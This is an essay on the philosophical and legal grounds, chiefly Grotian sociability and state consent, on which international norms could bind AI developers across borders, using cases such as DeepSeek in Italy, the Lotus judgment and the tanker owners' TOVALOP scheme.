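# Non-religious grounds for international norms that bind AI developers

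## What it means for a norm to bind an AI developer across borders

An international norm is a standard of conduct, such as the ban on torture, that is supposed to hold across borders whether or not any law contains it. Governments, lawyers and researchers now argue about which international norms should govern frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of the argument is about what the norms should require, such as which tests a developer should run before it releases a model. Underlying it is an older question about what makes a norm binding on someone who never agreed to it and who answers to a different government. Some answers rest on religious belief. Secular answers require no belief in God or revelation, but it is far from settled whether any of them can explain why a norm would bind a private company.

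A company could train a model in one country that harms people in another, where the company has no office and has signed no agreements. Parts of this have already happened. In December 2025 an unknown user began writing Spanish-language instructions for Claude, the chatbot of the American developer Anthropic, telling it to act as an elite hacker, find weak points in Mexican government networks, write code to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which relays the findings of the Israeli security firm Gambit Security, reports that within about a month the user had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

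In January 2025, the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek told the Italian data-protection regulator, the Garante, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The regulator disagreed. The same day, it ordered them to limit their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation, according to its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025).

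Neither case fits the supposition exactly. In Mexico a criminal stood between the developer and the victims, and in Italy the complaint was about the handling of data. But both leave open what the developer owed people in another country, and where that duty came from. Mexican law can punish the hacker if anyone finds the hacker, but that doesn't settle what the developer owed Mexican taxpayers before the first prompt. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned of the near-term prospect of harmful AI systems that cross jurisdictions, including some for which it may be impossible to say which jurisdiction they belong to.

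### Three meanings of "binding"

The word "binding" covers a moral duty, a legal duty and a rule backed by force, and speakers do not always say which they mean. (President Trump did say, when he called the safety commitments that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding"; there was no announced means of enforcement, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.)

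A moral duty holds because there are sound moral reasons for it. If DeepSeek ought to take care with strangers' data, it ought to do so even in a country with no privacy statute. A legal duty exists because a legal system contains it. The European Union's data-protection regulation requires a company outside the Union that handles covered data to appoint a representative inside it. DeepSeek had appointed nobody, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. A rule has force behind it when somebody can impose real consequences for breaking it. The Italian order looks weaker by that measure. The Garante, Italy's data-protection regulator, threatened administrative and criminal sanctions, but the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore later remarked that the regulator's claim to have "blocked" DeepSeek sounded optimistic with hindsight.

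The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held that to have a legal duty is to face a sovereign's command and some risk, however small, of suffering for disobedience. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains that few legal philosophers now accept this view, mainly because of criticism H. L. A. Hart published in 1961. Hart distinguished being *obliged* to do something from having an *obligation* to do it. Someone who hands a wallet to a mugger is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. A duty can also exist without the threat of punishment, since a country's highest court has a duty to apply the law although nobody will punish it for failing. And paying a fine does not buy the right to disobey the law, as an English court observed in 1984. This matters for AI developers because, if a duty were only the prospect of a fine, a company rich enough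 to ignore the fine would have hardly any duty left.

Frederick Schauer has revived the case for coercion as a central part of what law is. Green (2016), in *The forces of law*, answered that the force of law has three components: law imposes duties, uses coercion and exercises social power. Social power can make a rule hard for a developer to ignore because customers, staff and investors expect compliance, even where no court could reach the developer.

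The distinction between a binding norm and an enforced one matters more between countries than within one, because the international order has no general police force and no court that every state must answer to. The UN Security Council can issue binding decisions and authorise military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, most contemporary legal philosophers think international rules can still count as law, because coercion is not part of the concept of law. Joseph Raz imagined a society of angels who would never need punishing but could still have law to guide them. If that is right, weak enforcement casts much more doubt on how much international rules achieve than on whether they create duties.

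### Grounds and motives

The ground of a norm is what makes it binding, as distinct from the motive that leads someone to comply with it. Philosophers make a similar distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, for which a person acts. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The expected fall in child obesity counts in favour of the tax and may also be the minister's motive. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company, which would explain the act but not justify it.

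A developer might hold back a model until it has checked whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It might do so because its lawyers fear a fine. That fear would explain the delay only as long as the fine existed, and it would not show that the company owed the delay to anyone. The deaths that the model might cause can motivate an engineer who thinks about them, and they may also be what makes the delay a duty.

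Good behaviour is weak evidence that there is a ground for a norm to bind. The lawyer Louis Henkin observed in 1979 that nearly all states keep nearly all of their international obligations nearly all the time. Sceptics reply that states may simply be doing what suits them, and the compliance record alone cannot settle who is right. Similarly, a developer's spotless safety record does not establish that a norm binds it. Breach is also weak evidence that a norm does not bind, since people break real duties every day.

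Having a reason to do something is different from having a duty to do it, and the difference is not how weighty the reason is. A high court has weighty reasons not to overturn its own decisions too often, but no legal obligation to refrain. A walker has an obligation to keep off a stranger's lawn, though the reason for it may be trivial. On Raz's influential account, legal obligations have three features: they do not depend on the merits of the particular act they require, they apply whatever the subject's own goals are, and they require the subject to set aside at least some opposing considerations, including ordinary convenience. Critics have objected to the third feature, and some would say that a duty only creates a presumption against weighing those considerations, which strong enough facts can rebut. On either version, a developer with a duty to test before release still has that duty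 when a rival launches a better product.

### Rules made by states, models made by companies

International law has two main sources, treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only the states that have joined it. Custom is general practice that states accept as law, and it can bind a state that never had the chance to agree to it. For example, a newly independent country is bound by customary rules that existed before it did. Lawyers also speak of soft law, meaning declarations, principles and recommendations that create no legal duty but can shape expectations and later legislation.

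The first international norms on AI were soft law, which still makes up most of what Baker (2024) surveyed in *International law and advanced AI*. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which binds none of them. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, followed with a Framework Convention on AI. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, counts it as the first binding agreement on the subject with a global focus, but is unimpressed because its 36 articles restate a broad consensus on dignity, transparency and accountability and, like most international law, leave it to states to secure compliance.

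International rules arise and change mainly through the consent of states, as Pavel (2025) notes in *The ethics of state consent to international law* before questioning how much that consent is worth. But companies build nearly all of the most powerful AI models, using privately made chips and commercial data centres. Baker explains that a treaty could reach these companies by requiring each member state to pass domestic laws or, less commonly, by placing duties on the companies directly. Even with direct duties, states would do most of the enforcing.

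Some earlier technologies were easier to govern across borders. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for gene-splicing, which many countries soon turned into laws or conditions of funding. Chesterman points out that almost all of the biologists worked at public institutions and that they trusted one another to respect a pause. In 2017 AI researchers drafted their own principles at the same conference centre. Chesterman describes the result as one of dozens of such documents, in a field too scattered and competitive to monitor easily.

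The field has grown since. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier contest in the United States as largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also make models. China has dozens of competitive developers. Foreigners tend to know DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also maintain model families, as do younger firms such as MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, which released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, is a food-delivery company. Chinese developers are also a major force in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of an open-weight model can have users in a country without ever having dealt with anybody there, so the hypothetical company with no office and no signature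 is quite close to ordinary business.

### Why look for a secular ground

A norm for AI developers in different countries has to bind people who do not share a religion. The Chinese Communist Party is officially atheist, and American developers employ and sell to Christians, Hindus, Muslims, Jews and people with no faith. If the norm rests on a sacred text, people who reject the text may still comply out of prudence or politeness, but the text gives them no reason to think the norm binds them.

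A second reason for using non-religious grounds comes from history. Medieval Europeans framed universal norms in Christian terms, and rulers sometimes used those terms cynically to excuse their own wrongs, though some Spanish theologians used the same beliefs to criticize the conquistadors. Still, people outside a faith have little say in how its authorities interpret its rules, so it is hard to ask them to accept a law on those terms. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius claimed that his system of law would hold even if God did not exist. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, this step opened international law to people whom a Christian foundation would have excluded.

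Grotius was a believer, and justifying norms on non-religious grounds doesn't require anyone to give up their faith. A Catholic can believe that God wants people to keep their promises and also see why promises bind for reasons an atheist would accept. Pope Francis and The Elders, a secular group of former politicians, both urged a binding treaty on the development and use of AI.

Secular claims about human nature, or about what reason requires, can still divide people as sharply as theology does, and some believers think that no secular ground can oblige anyone by itself. Leaving religion out removes one known obstacle to agreement, but people have to be persuaded by argument to accept the grounds that remain.

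### Four grounds and two tests

Four secular grounds are the most useful here. *Sociability* is the human need and inclination to live with others in an ordered way, which is supposed to give rise to duties to maintain that order. *Consent* binds a party because it has agreed, in words or by its conduct. Under *reciprocity*, a party owes restraint to others for as long as they restrain themselves. A *shared interest* is an outcome that all parties have reason to want or to avoid, such as a common disaster, and each is said to owe the others its part in securing or preventing it.

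Political philosophers have long debated similar ideas. Some hold that citizens must obey their state because they consented to do so in return for its benefits. Others hold that it would be unfair to take the benefits and give nothing back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have thoroughly challenged all the main arguments of this sort, and that some philosophers have concluded that law is not entitled to all the authority it claims. Arguments that have difficulty showing why citizens must obey a government with courts and a police force will be no easier to apply to a company on another continent.

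Each ground therefore has to pass two tests, the first of which is whether it creates a duty at all. A developer that risks a catastrophe that would destroy it too is foolish, but it takes more argument to show that the developer wrongs somebody, and that it would still be doing wrong even if the gamble served its own interests.

Another question is whether a company can bear the duty, meaning that it owes the duty and can be held to account for it. Philosophers worked out most of these grounds for human beings, who have needs and a conscience, or for states, which have territory and sign treaties. A company acts through officers who can leave, and its owners can sell their shares at any time. National law routinely imposes duties on companies anyway, as when the Garante addressed its order to two companies by name. Lawyers dispute whether international law can do so directly, and the answer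 may differ from one ground to the next. A treaty between China and Italy could bind both governments, but DeepSeek could still owe Italian users nothing under it until one of the two countries wrote the duty into its own law.

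## Sociability: duties that come from living together

Hugo Grotius gave the classic argument that people owe one another duties simply because they live together. He wrote in France during the Thirty Years' War and complained that Christian rulers took up arms for trivial reasons or for none. He wanted to show that some rules still bound them. He makes the argument in *The Preliminary Discourse Concerning the Certainty of Right* (1625, reissued 2013), which opens his treatise on the rights of war and peace.

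### Carneades and the reply

Grotius thought it pointless to write about law between nations if there was no such law, so he began with the best case against it. He attributed that case to Carneades, a Greek philosopher of the second century BC who could argue either side of a question equally well. Carneades argued that people make laws for their own advantage, which is why laws differ between countries and change over time. He also argued that all animals, including humans, are naturally driven to look after themselves. He concluded that natural justice either doesn't exist or is very foolish, because it makes people harm their own interests to serve others.

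Casleton, in *Grotius Contra Carneades*, separates two objections here. The first is that most people cannot bring themselves to act against their own interest, so a law that requires it is useless as a standard. The second is that doing so would be irrational even if they could. Both are familiar in business, where people argue that shareholders would never accept a decision against their interest and would be right to refuse it.

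Grotius denied that people are by nature purely self-interested. He thought they also want to live with others, peacefully and in an order that makes sense to them. Small children show compassion before anyone teaches them to. Adults can act on general principles, and they have speech, which Grotius saw as a tool for living in society. Liberty Matters' *Grotius on the Law of Nature, the Law of Nations* describes this desire for society as a disposition to live by rules rather than a general empathy. That seems right, and it matters for duties across borders because rules can hold at distances where empathy tends to fade.

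Grotius derived from this desire the rules that an ordered common life requires. People must leave alone what belongs to others, and return what they have taken along with any profit they made from it. They must keep their promises and repair the damage they cause through their own fault. Those who break the rules deserve punishment. He deliberately kept the list short, leaving out acts that may be good but that the recipient cannot strictly demand, such as favouring the poor over the rich when giving something away.

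Grotius gave two answers to the charge of foolishness. The first was that a citizen who breaks the law for a quick gain weakens the order that protects their own future, and a nation that breaks the laws common to all nations does the same. Even the strongest states sometimes need trade or allies. This answer alone would concede a good deal to Carneades, since it bases justice on long-term self-interest. So Grotius added that following right would be wise even if it brought no profit, because human nature leads that way.

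Scholars dispute how much weight to put on that addition. Richard Tuck, in the introduction to Grotius's *The Rights of War and Peace* (2005), argues that Grotius put self-preservation first and was closer to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes than Grotius's admirers like to think. Casleton replies that the remark about acting without profit would make no sense if advantage were the only consideration.

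### "Even if there were no God"

Grotius wrote that the rules he had set out would still hold even if we granted that "there is no God, or that he takes no Care of human ...", a supposition he thought wicked. He did not mean to separate law from religion, though people often quote the sentence as the moment when the two separated. He then said that people ought to obey God in everything, and that God's free will is another source of right besides nature. He even thought that natural law could be credited to God, who chose to give humans the nature it comes from.

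The thought was not new either. Contreras (2023), in *Was Hugo Grotius a Rationalist?*, calls it a counterfactual that scholastic theologians had used since the fourteenth century. Grotius himself had started from the opposite view. In an early manuscript, he declared that whatever God has shown to be his will is law (quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hugo Grotius*, 2005). He also softened the 1625 text six years later, when he was hoping to return home, though he kept the sentence about God. Tuck notes that he dropped the word "necessarily" from a statement that natural law derives from principles within human beings.

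Grotius thought that anyone who accepted his account of human nature had to accept the rules, whatever they believed about God. But claiming that the argument works without God does not prove that it does, and an atheist could agree that the rules are sensible without agreeing that they are duties.

### Whether living together obliges anyone

Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian a generation older than Grotius, had already separated reasons from duties, calling them counsel and law. Darwall (2023), in *Grotius*, ties the difference to blame: a person who breaks a law without excuse is to blame, while a person who ignores good counsel need not be. Suárez believed that human nature could make an act wrong, but that only God's command could oblige people to avoid it. Grotius accepted the distinction, so he needed something other than a command to turn good advice into law. In the twentieth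 century, Elizabeth Anscombe raised the same difficulty against modern moral philosophy.

The historian of ethics Terence Irwin thinks Grotius never meant to do without God's command. On Irwin's reading, nature determines what is right and God makes it binding. If so, a developer could work out from sociability alone what decent conduct is, but sociability alone could not oblige the developer to behave that way.

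Casleton has good textual evidence against Irwin. Grotius put the obligation to keep promises among the rules that would hold without God. Later in the treatise, he described certain acts as obligatory or unlawful in themselves and said that God commands or forbids them for that reason. Jean Barbeyrac, who edited Grotius in the eighteenth century, read him the same way and objected, because he thought only a superior could impose an obligation.

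Darwall tries to derive the obligation from the idea of society itself. He argues that the relations Grotius mentions, such as those between citizens, allies, or parents and children, already include the authority to make demands. On this reading, sociability is a drive to live with others on terms of mutual accountability, where each person can demand certain things of the rest and must answer to them. Darwall admits that this goes well beyond what Grotius states. Casleton adds that the reading relies on an English translation that defines a right as a power of "demanding what is due", whereas the Latin refers only to a credit and a matching debt.

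Casleton's own reading is Stoic. The ancient Stoics held that people start by caring for their bodies and, as their reason matures, come to value acting well far above comfort or wealth. On this view, justice is part of a good human life, so someone who loses money by acting justly gives up a lesser good for a greater one. The aim of living well as a human being can also rule out some acts altogether, just as a card player who wants to win honestly has a reason not to cheat, however useful cheating would be. Casleton argues that people cannot opt out of the aim of living well because they cannot stop being human.

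Darwall objects that all such views give the wrong kind of reason. Whether paying a debt would benefit the debtor is irrelevant to the duty to pay it. This objection is hard to answer in the case of AI developers. Taxpayers whose records leak protest that somebody owed them more care, not that the people responsible have failed to flourish. Casleton may well be right about what Grotius believed, but Darwall's version better explains why a stranger abroad would have a claim on a developer, and it can be a good argument even if Grotius never made it.

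### Weakness, fear and trade

Grotius held that people would want society even if they did not need it. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the next generation, gave need a much larger role. A human alone is weak, short of everything and quick to injure others, so humans have to be sociable to survive. He described the sociable attitude as one in which a mutual obligation binds each person to every other. But Pufendorf derived this obligation from God's command, as Darwall notes, and without God his account of human weakness is only advice about how to survive.

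Hobbes denied that society comes naturally to people. He thought they join together out of fear and for gain, and cannot count on peace without a common power over them. Kingsbury and Straumann (2010), in *The State of Nature and Commercial Sociability*, compare the three writers on obligation beyond the state and argue that Hobbes's natural law in that setting was essentially prudential, not moral. Noel Malcolm, a historian of Hobbes, disagrees. A developer that reasoned only from prudence would test its models only as long as it thought skipping the tests would put it in danger.

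Kingsbury and Straumann also argue that historians underrate what commerce did for the international legal order. Trade can get people who share no government used to dealing with one another by rules. This helps fill a gap in any secular version of Grotius, who counted all people as kin partly because scripture traces them to the same first parents. Without that premise, it is harder to explain why a developer in California and a nurse in Jakarta live together in any sense, but trade already connects them if the nurse's hospital uses the developer's model.

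Trade does not connect a developer to everyone its model can hurt. Some of these people have never used the model or heard of the developer, and their only connection to the developer is its power to harm them. But Grotius's rules on property and damage do not require earlier dealings between the parties, and a rule that protected only customers from injury would do little to keep the peace.

### What it would require of a developer

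Duties grounded in sociability bind private parties as well as states. The first book of Grotius's treatise, translated as *On the Law of War and Peace*, begins with disputes among those who have no common civil law, from kings and peoples to the unconnected families of the Bible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hugo Grotius* includes private parties among those whose disputes he meant to cover, which fits his earlier work as a lawyer defending a ship seizure for the Dutch East India Company. He also rejected the view that Christians owed nothing to non-Christians, and held that natural law bound every rational and social being, whatever its beliefs. DeepSeek could tell the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it, but that argument would not release it from a duty of this kind.

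The argument should not depend on Grotius's reputation, though. Parry (2014) argues in *What Is the Grotian Tradition in International Law?* that lawyers after the Second World War largely invented the tradition that links Grotius to human rights and limits on sovereignty. Tuck considers Grotius more of an apologist for aggression than many writers of his day.

Some of the duties follow directly from Grotius's list. A developer that promises a foreign hospital not to keep its patients' records must not keep them. A developer that causes damage through its own fault must repair it. In the chapter that Neff (2013) titles *On damage caused through injury, and the obligation arising therefrom*, Grotius traced this obligation to natural law and counted every fault as a wrong. An older translation, *On Damages Occasioned by Injury and the Obligation to Repair Them*, summarises the same chapter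 as covering the main wrongdoer, accessories and people whose neglect leads to injury. Under this rule, the guilt of the hacker who stole Mexican government data with Claude's help would not automatically clear the company whose tool the hacker used, although someone would still have to show that the company was at fault.

Grotius's list covers damage but not danger, so the duty not to endanger strangers needs further argument. What belongs to other people includes their lives and limbs as well as their goods. Nobody can repair a death, so a rule that let people take any risk as long as they paid afterwards would fail to protect what matters most. Also, if people must repair the damage they cause through fault, there must be a standard of care they could have met beforehand. These points support a duty to take care not to expose strangers to serious harm.

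This morality requires little. On Tuck's reading, people outside a shared political community must not injure one another without need, but they do not have to help. Sociability alone would therefore not oblige a developer to offer its medical models to poor countries. But such limited duties are easier for people with different beliefs to accept. European traders and the rulers they met around the Indian Ocean had no law or religion in common, so the principles for their dealings had to be few and plain. Tuck observes that there was no point in telling a king in Sumatra that Aristotle's ethics was universally true. Similarly, an American and a Chinese developer could both accept a rule against endangering strangers even if they disagreed about nearly everything else in ethics.

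### A release decision

Suppose that a developer in California is about to publish an open-weight model, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded it. Its tests suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance that within a year someone will use the model to shut down hospital systems in Indonesia, where the developer has no office, and that 2,000 patients will die. That comes to two expected deaths. Three more months of work would lower the chance to one in ten thousand, or 0.2 expected deaths, and would cost $10 million in lost sales. (The figures are invented, and real estimates would be much rougher.)

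Carneades would advise the company to publish now unless lawsuits, sanctions or bad press were likely to cost it more than $10 million. The Indonesian patients would matter only for the trouble they could cause the company. If sociability creates duties, their lives belong to them, and the company has no more right to risk them for revenue than a factory owner has to store explosives beside a neighbour's house to save on rent. It therefore owes them the three-month delay. It also owed them the tests, because it could not have taken care to avoid a danger it had never looked for. It probably also owes the Indonesian authorities a warning, so that hospitals can prepare.

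After the three-month delay, a one-in-ten-thousand risk remains. Sociability cannot require the company to eliminate it, because roads, medicines and shipping also kill strangers, and people could hardly live together without them. A $10 million delay is easy to justify to a patient in Jakarta. The decision would be harder if the delay cost $10 billion and also held back a tool that would help the same hospitals catch infections early. The idea of an ordered common life doesn't determine how much money or benefit to others is worth a given risk of death.

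It also does not settle who should decide. In the example, the company both estimates the danger and chooses how much of it is tolerable, and it earns more if both judgments are lenient. Grotius left a similar gap when he wrote about punishment. He said natural reason shows that a wrongdoer may be punished but not who ought to do it. He was willing to let private parties judge and punish for themselves, a precedent that gives little reassurance about leaving the decision to developers.

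### Objections

The oldest objection to Grotius is that he infers what people must do from what they are like. People are also inclined to dominate one another, but nobody infers a duty to dominate. Darwall accepts part of this objection, agreeing that a desire for company, or even a universal love of humanity, would support only advice, not a duty. He therefore includes the authority to make demands in his account of sociability from the start, but then he seems to have assumed the duty he needed to explain.

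A better reply starts from the demands that developers make themselves. A company that protests when a foreign rival steals its model's weights is claiming that the thief had no right to take them, even though the thief never signed anything and may live under a government that approves of the theft. The company can hardly claim that authority over strangers while denying them any in return. It could stay consistent by dropping the complaint and relying on better security, but few companies would want to. This reply shows only that developers already treat such duties as real, and a determined sceptic can still say that they and everyone else are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it rash to suppose that Grotius solved the problem of why anyone should obey natural law.

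Critics can also say that "do not endanger strangers" is too vague to settle which tests a developer should run or what result should stop a release. They are right, and Grotius would have agreed. According to Contreras, he thought that only a few truths followed from natural law with certainty, such as that exchange must be reciprocal, and he left the rest to human decision, including the size of the fine for a theft. The duty to drive carefully is equally vague until somebody sets a speed limit, but racing past a school is wrong even on a road without one. Similarly, a developer that ran no tests on a powerful model would be in the wrong under any reasonable threshold. The vagueness is a bigger problem between countries, because if China and the United States set different limits, sociability gives no reason to prefer either, as long as both are within reason.

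The remaining objection is that a company has no social nature, since it feels neither a need for companionship nor the compassion that children feel for one another. This is a serious problem for the Stoic reading, because that reading makes justice part of a human life, which a company does not have. Its directors do, and they remain bound as individuals, but their duties leave with them when they resign. Darwall's version requires only that the bearer of the duty can understand a demand, act on general principles and answer for what it has done, and a company can do all of this through its officers. Grotius also applied his rules to states, which lack social feelings too. He thought that even the strongest state would sometimes need foreigners, and so does a developer that buys its chips abroad and hires engineers from all over the world.

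## Consent: duties that come from agreement

An agreement can settle which of two reasonable safety limits for AI models applies, which sociability alone cannot do. Once China and the United States sign a treaty that sets a single limit, each owes the other compliance with it. Many international lawyers have gone further and held that only agreement can bind a state. On this view, called positivism, sovereign states have no superior who could legislate for them, so a rule binds a state because that state accepted it.

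### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish coal ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The Turkish ship broke in two and eight people died. After the Lotus reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner for what he did aboard a French ship unless a rule of international law allowed it. Turkey answered that it could try him as long as no rule forbade it.

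The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 its judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court reasoned that international law governs relations between independent states, so the rules that bind them "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties or in generally accepted usages. It concluded that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Lawyers derived the Lotus principle from this reasoning, under which a state may do whatever international law does not forbid.

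Turkey had this freedom but Demons did not, and he spent thirty-nine days in custody under a law he had never accepted. The Court noted that many countries treat an offence as committed on their own territory if its effects occur there. By similar reasoning, Italy could apply its data-protection law to DeepSeek without China's agreement, unless some rule forbade it. But the Court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, so Italian officials could not go to China to enforce their order. Governments that disliked the result in Demons's case later changed the rule by agreeing to treaties that generally reserve such prosecutions for the ship's flag state or the officer's own country.

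The consent view is most attractive where the parties share neither a religion nor a morality. An American negotiator can show that a treaty binds China by pointing to China's signature, without proving anything about God or human nature. Governments that sign the same treaty owe the same thing, even if one signed out of religious conviction and another to protect its exports. A small state also has the same right to refuse as a large one, at least on paper.

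### Why an agreement binds

Duties that come from agreement rely on the rule that agreements must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*). If states must keep their agreements only because they once agreed to do so, something must have made that earlier agreement binding, and so on without end. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the rule, but Follesdal points out in *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority* that several states never joined the convention, and that joining could bind the others only if consent already had the power to bind.

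James Brierly, a British international lawyer, concluded in the 1920s that consent could not be the foundation of international law. He thought that law binds people, alone or organised in states, because as reasonable beings they have to believe that order, not chaos, governs the world they live in. This ends the regress, but it returns to something close to Grotius's ordered common life and to the difficulties of deriving a duty from it.

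Hart agreed that a rule about promises has to exist before a signature can create an obligation, but he saw no need for a further rule to support it. In his account, a group's most basic rules exist because its members use them as standards and criticise those who break them. States treat agreements this way, even when they are making excuses for breaking one. This explains well how treaties can be law, but it doesn't give a sceptic a reason why anyone ought to respect the practice.

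In a more recent reply, Follesdal draws on Hart and on the philosophers Neil MacCormick and T. M. Scanlon to argue that breaking an undertaking manipulates the people who relied on it. A state signs a treaty because it wants others to count on its future conduct and change their plans accordingly. If it then breaks the treaty, it has used them. This is a form of harm, and the duty to avoid it doesn't depend on an earlier promise.

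Follesdal prefers this principle to the idea that breaking a treaty is unfair to the states that have kept it, because a state must keep a treaty even before it has gained anything from other states' compliance. The principle also helps explain why a signature extracted by fraud or force creates no duty, since the ability to commit oneself is valuable only to someone with a real choice. An aggressor that signs a peace treaty under lawful military pressure is still bound, because it had no right to continue the war.

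Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's version is circular. People can reasonably rely on a promise only if they think the promisor has a reason to keep it, but their reliance was supposed to supply that reason. Kolodny and Wallace suggest that an existing practice of keeping promises breaks the circle by giving people something to rely on at the start. With that repair, Scanlon's version is probably the best of the three replies for thinking about AI developers, because a company can deliberately create expectations as easily as a state can. Its drawback is that consent no longer grounds the duty and is only one way of triggering a more general duty not to harm people by misleading them.

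### Rules that nobody signed

Custom binds states that never expressly agreed to it. Suárez and many later writers explained this by saying that states agree tacitly when they go along with a practice. But it is hard to tell tacit agreement from habit or from giving in to a stronger neighbour, and somebody still has to decide what the silent state agreed to. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, abandoned the idea in its 2018 conclusions on custom, which describe the required attitude as legal conviction rather than formal consent.

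New states are an awkward case for consent because the rules existed before they did. Follesdal answers that a sovereign state is partly defined by its power to make treaties, and that this power consists of rules about who can sign, when a signature counts and what cancels it. A state therefore cannot claim the power and reject the rules. This argument works well for the law of treaties but is less convincing for customs that have little to do with being a state.

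Peremptory norms, such as the bans on slavery, torture and genocide, are even harder to explain by consent. No state may opt out of them, and a treaty between two states to commit genocide would be void. A new peremptory norm can even cancel a treaty that was valid when the parties signed it. If all of states' obligations came from their own will, it is hard to see why two states could not validly agree to set these norms aside.

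Follesdal thinks the duty not to frustrate expectations also covers much of custom, since a state that takes part in a practice leads others to expect it to continue. He warns that powerful states can sustain the customs that suit them. If a custom on testing AI models ever develops, a few governments with frontier developers will have done most to shape it.

### Should states be able to refuse?

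Some critics accept that consent can bind but object to giving every state a veto. In *Against Consent* (2012), the law professor Andrew Guzman argued that international lawyers rely on consent far too much, because a state that benefits from existing arrangements can block changes that would help nearly everyone. Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) connects the problem to global public goods, such as a stable climate, which countries enjoy whether or not they contribute to them. Each government is tempted to leave the contributions to others, and it can do so if the rules bind only states that agree to them.

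An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Suppose forty countries require developers to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, and a forty-first refuses and invites developers to move there. The forty bear the costs of the requirement, but a model trained in the forty-first can still endanger them all.

Follesdal agrees that requiring consent can favor the status quo and block urgently needed treaties, but he defends it within limits. The right to refuse protects weaker states from domination. The power to commit makes governments more predictable and lets them obtain things from others that they could not get if nobody believed their promises. Where these benefits are small or holdouts are abusing their position, he would allow other ways of making law, such as the majority voting that European Union members have accepted for some decisions.

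No rule about smaller holdouts would settle the matter for AI, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers.

Dropping the veto would not settle who could impose a rule on either of them. A more modest remedy is to ask for consent in stages. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention, a treaty in which states first accept general duties and add the details later through protocols. They warn that such a treaty could easily be ineffective, and they would include specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree.

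### Developers and the tanker owners

Companies have no power to make treaties, so a developer cannot be bound as a party to one. It can still agree to duties directly, either by signing a contract, as seabed mining companies do with an international authority, or by making a public undertaking, as developers did at the Seoul summit in 2024 and at the White House in 2026. It might also agree by conduct. A company that sells its chatbot in Italy, and could leave, has arguably accepted Italian law for as long as it stays. That argument doesn't apply to a developer that releases an open-weight model and deals with nobody in Italy.

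TOVALOP, an agreement among tanker owners, is a good test of how far direct consent can go. In March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its whole cargo of crude oil, which polluted coasts in England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. At the time, recovering the costs broadly depended on proving that the shipowner had been negligent, according to *Our History* by ITOPF, the federation that tanker owners set up to run TOVALOP. Britain pressed for new international rules, while seven oil companies, including BP, Esso and Shell, worked on their own agreement.

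ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018) recounts that they also needed the independent tanker owners and the liability insurers to join. When the agreement took full effect in October 1969, it covered half of the world's tanker tonnage, and within six months it covered 80 per cent. By 1977 members had 98 per cent of the "Free World" fleet, and some Eastern bloc tankers had joined too, according to the conference paper *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). Communist and capitalist shipowners had to agree on little beyond who would pay for oil spills.

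Tanker owners who joined Tovalop agreed to remove any oil their ships spilled or repay governments' reasonable clean-up costs, whether or not the owners were at fault. They also had to insure themselves against these costs. *General Average and Arbitration/Tovalop/Special Provisions*, in the legal handbook Voyage Charters, explains that members took on by contract obligations that the law might not otherwise have imposed. It gives the basic limit on liability for one incident as $160 per ton of the ship or $16.8 million, whichever was less.

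The members revised the scheme in 1978 to mirror the main treaty on liability for oil spills, after about eighteen months of negotiations, according to Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP*. In its later form, the scheme allowed claims from people who had suffered pollution damage, as well as from those who had paid for the response, if they notified the owner in writing within two years. Claimants did not have to be members, so consent by one side can create duties towards people who have signed nothing.

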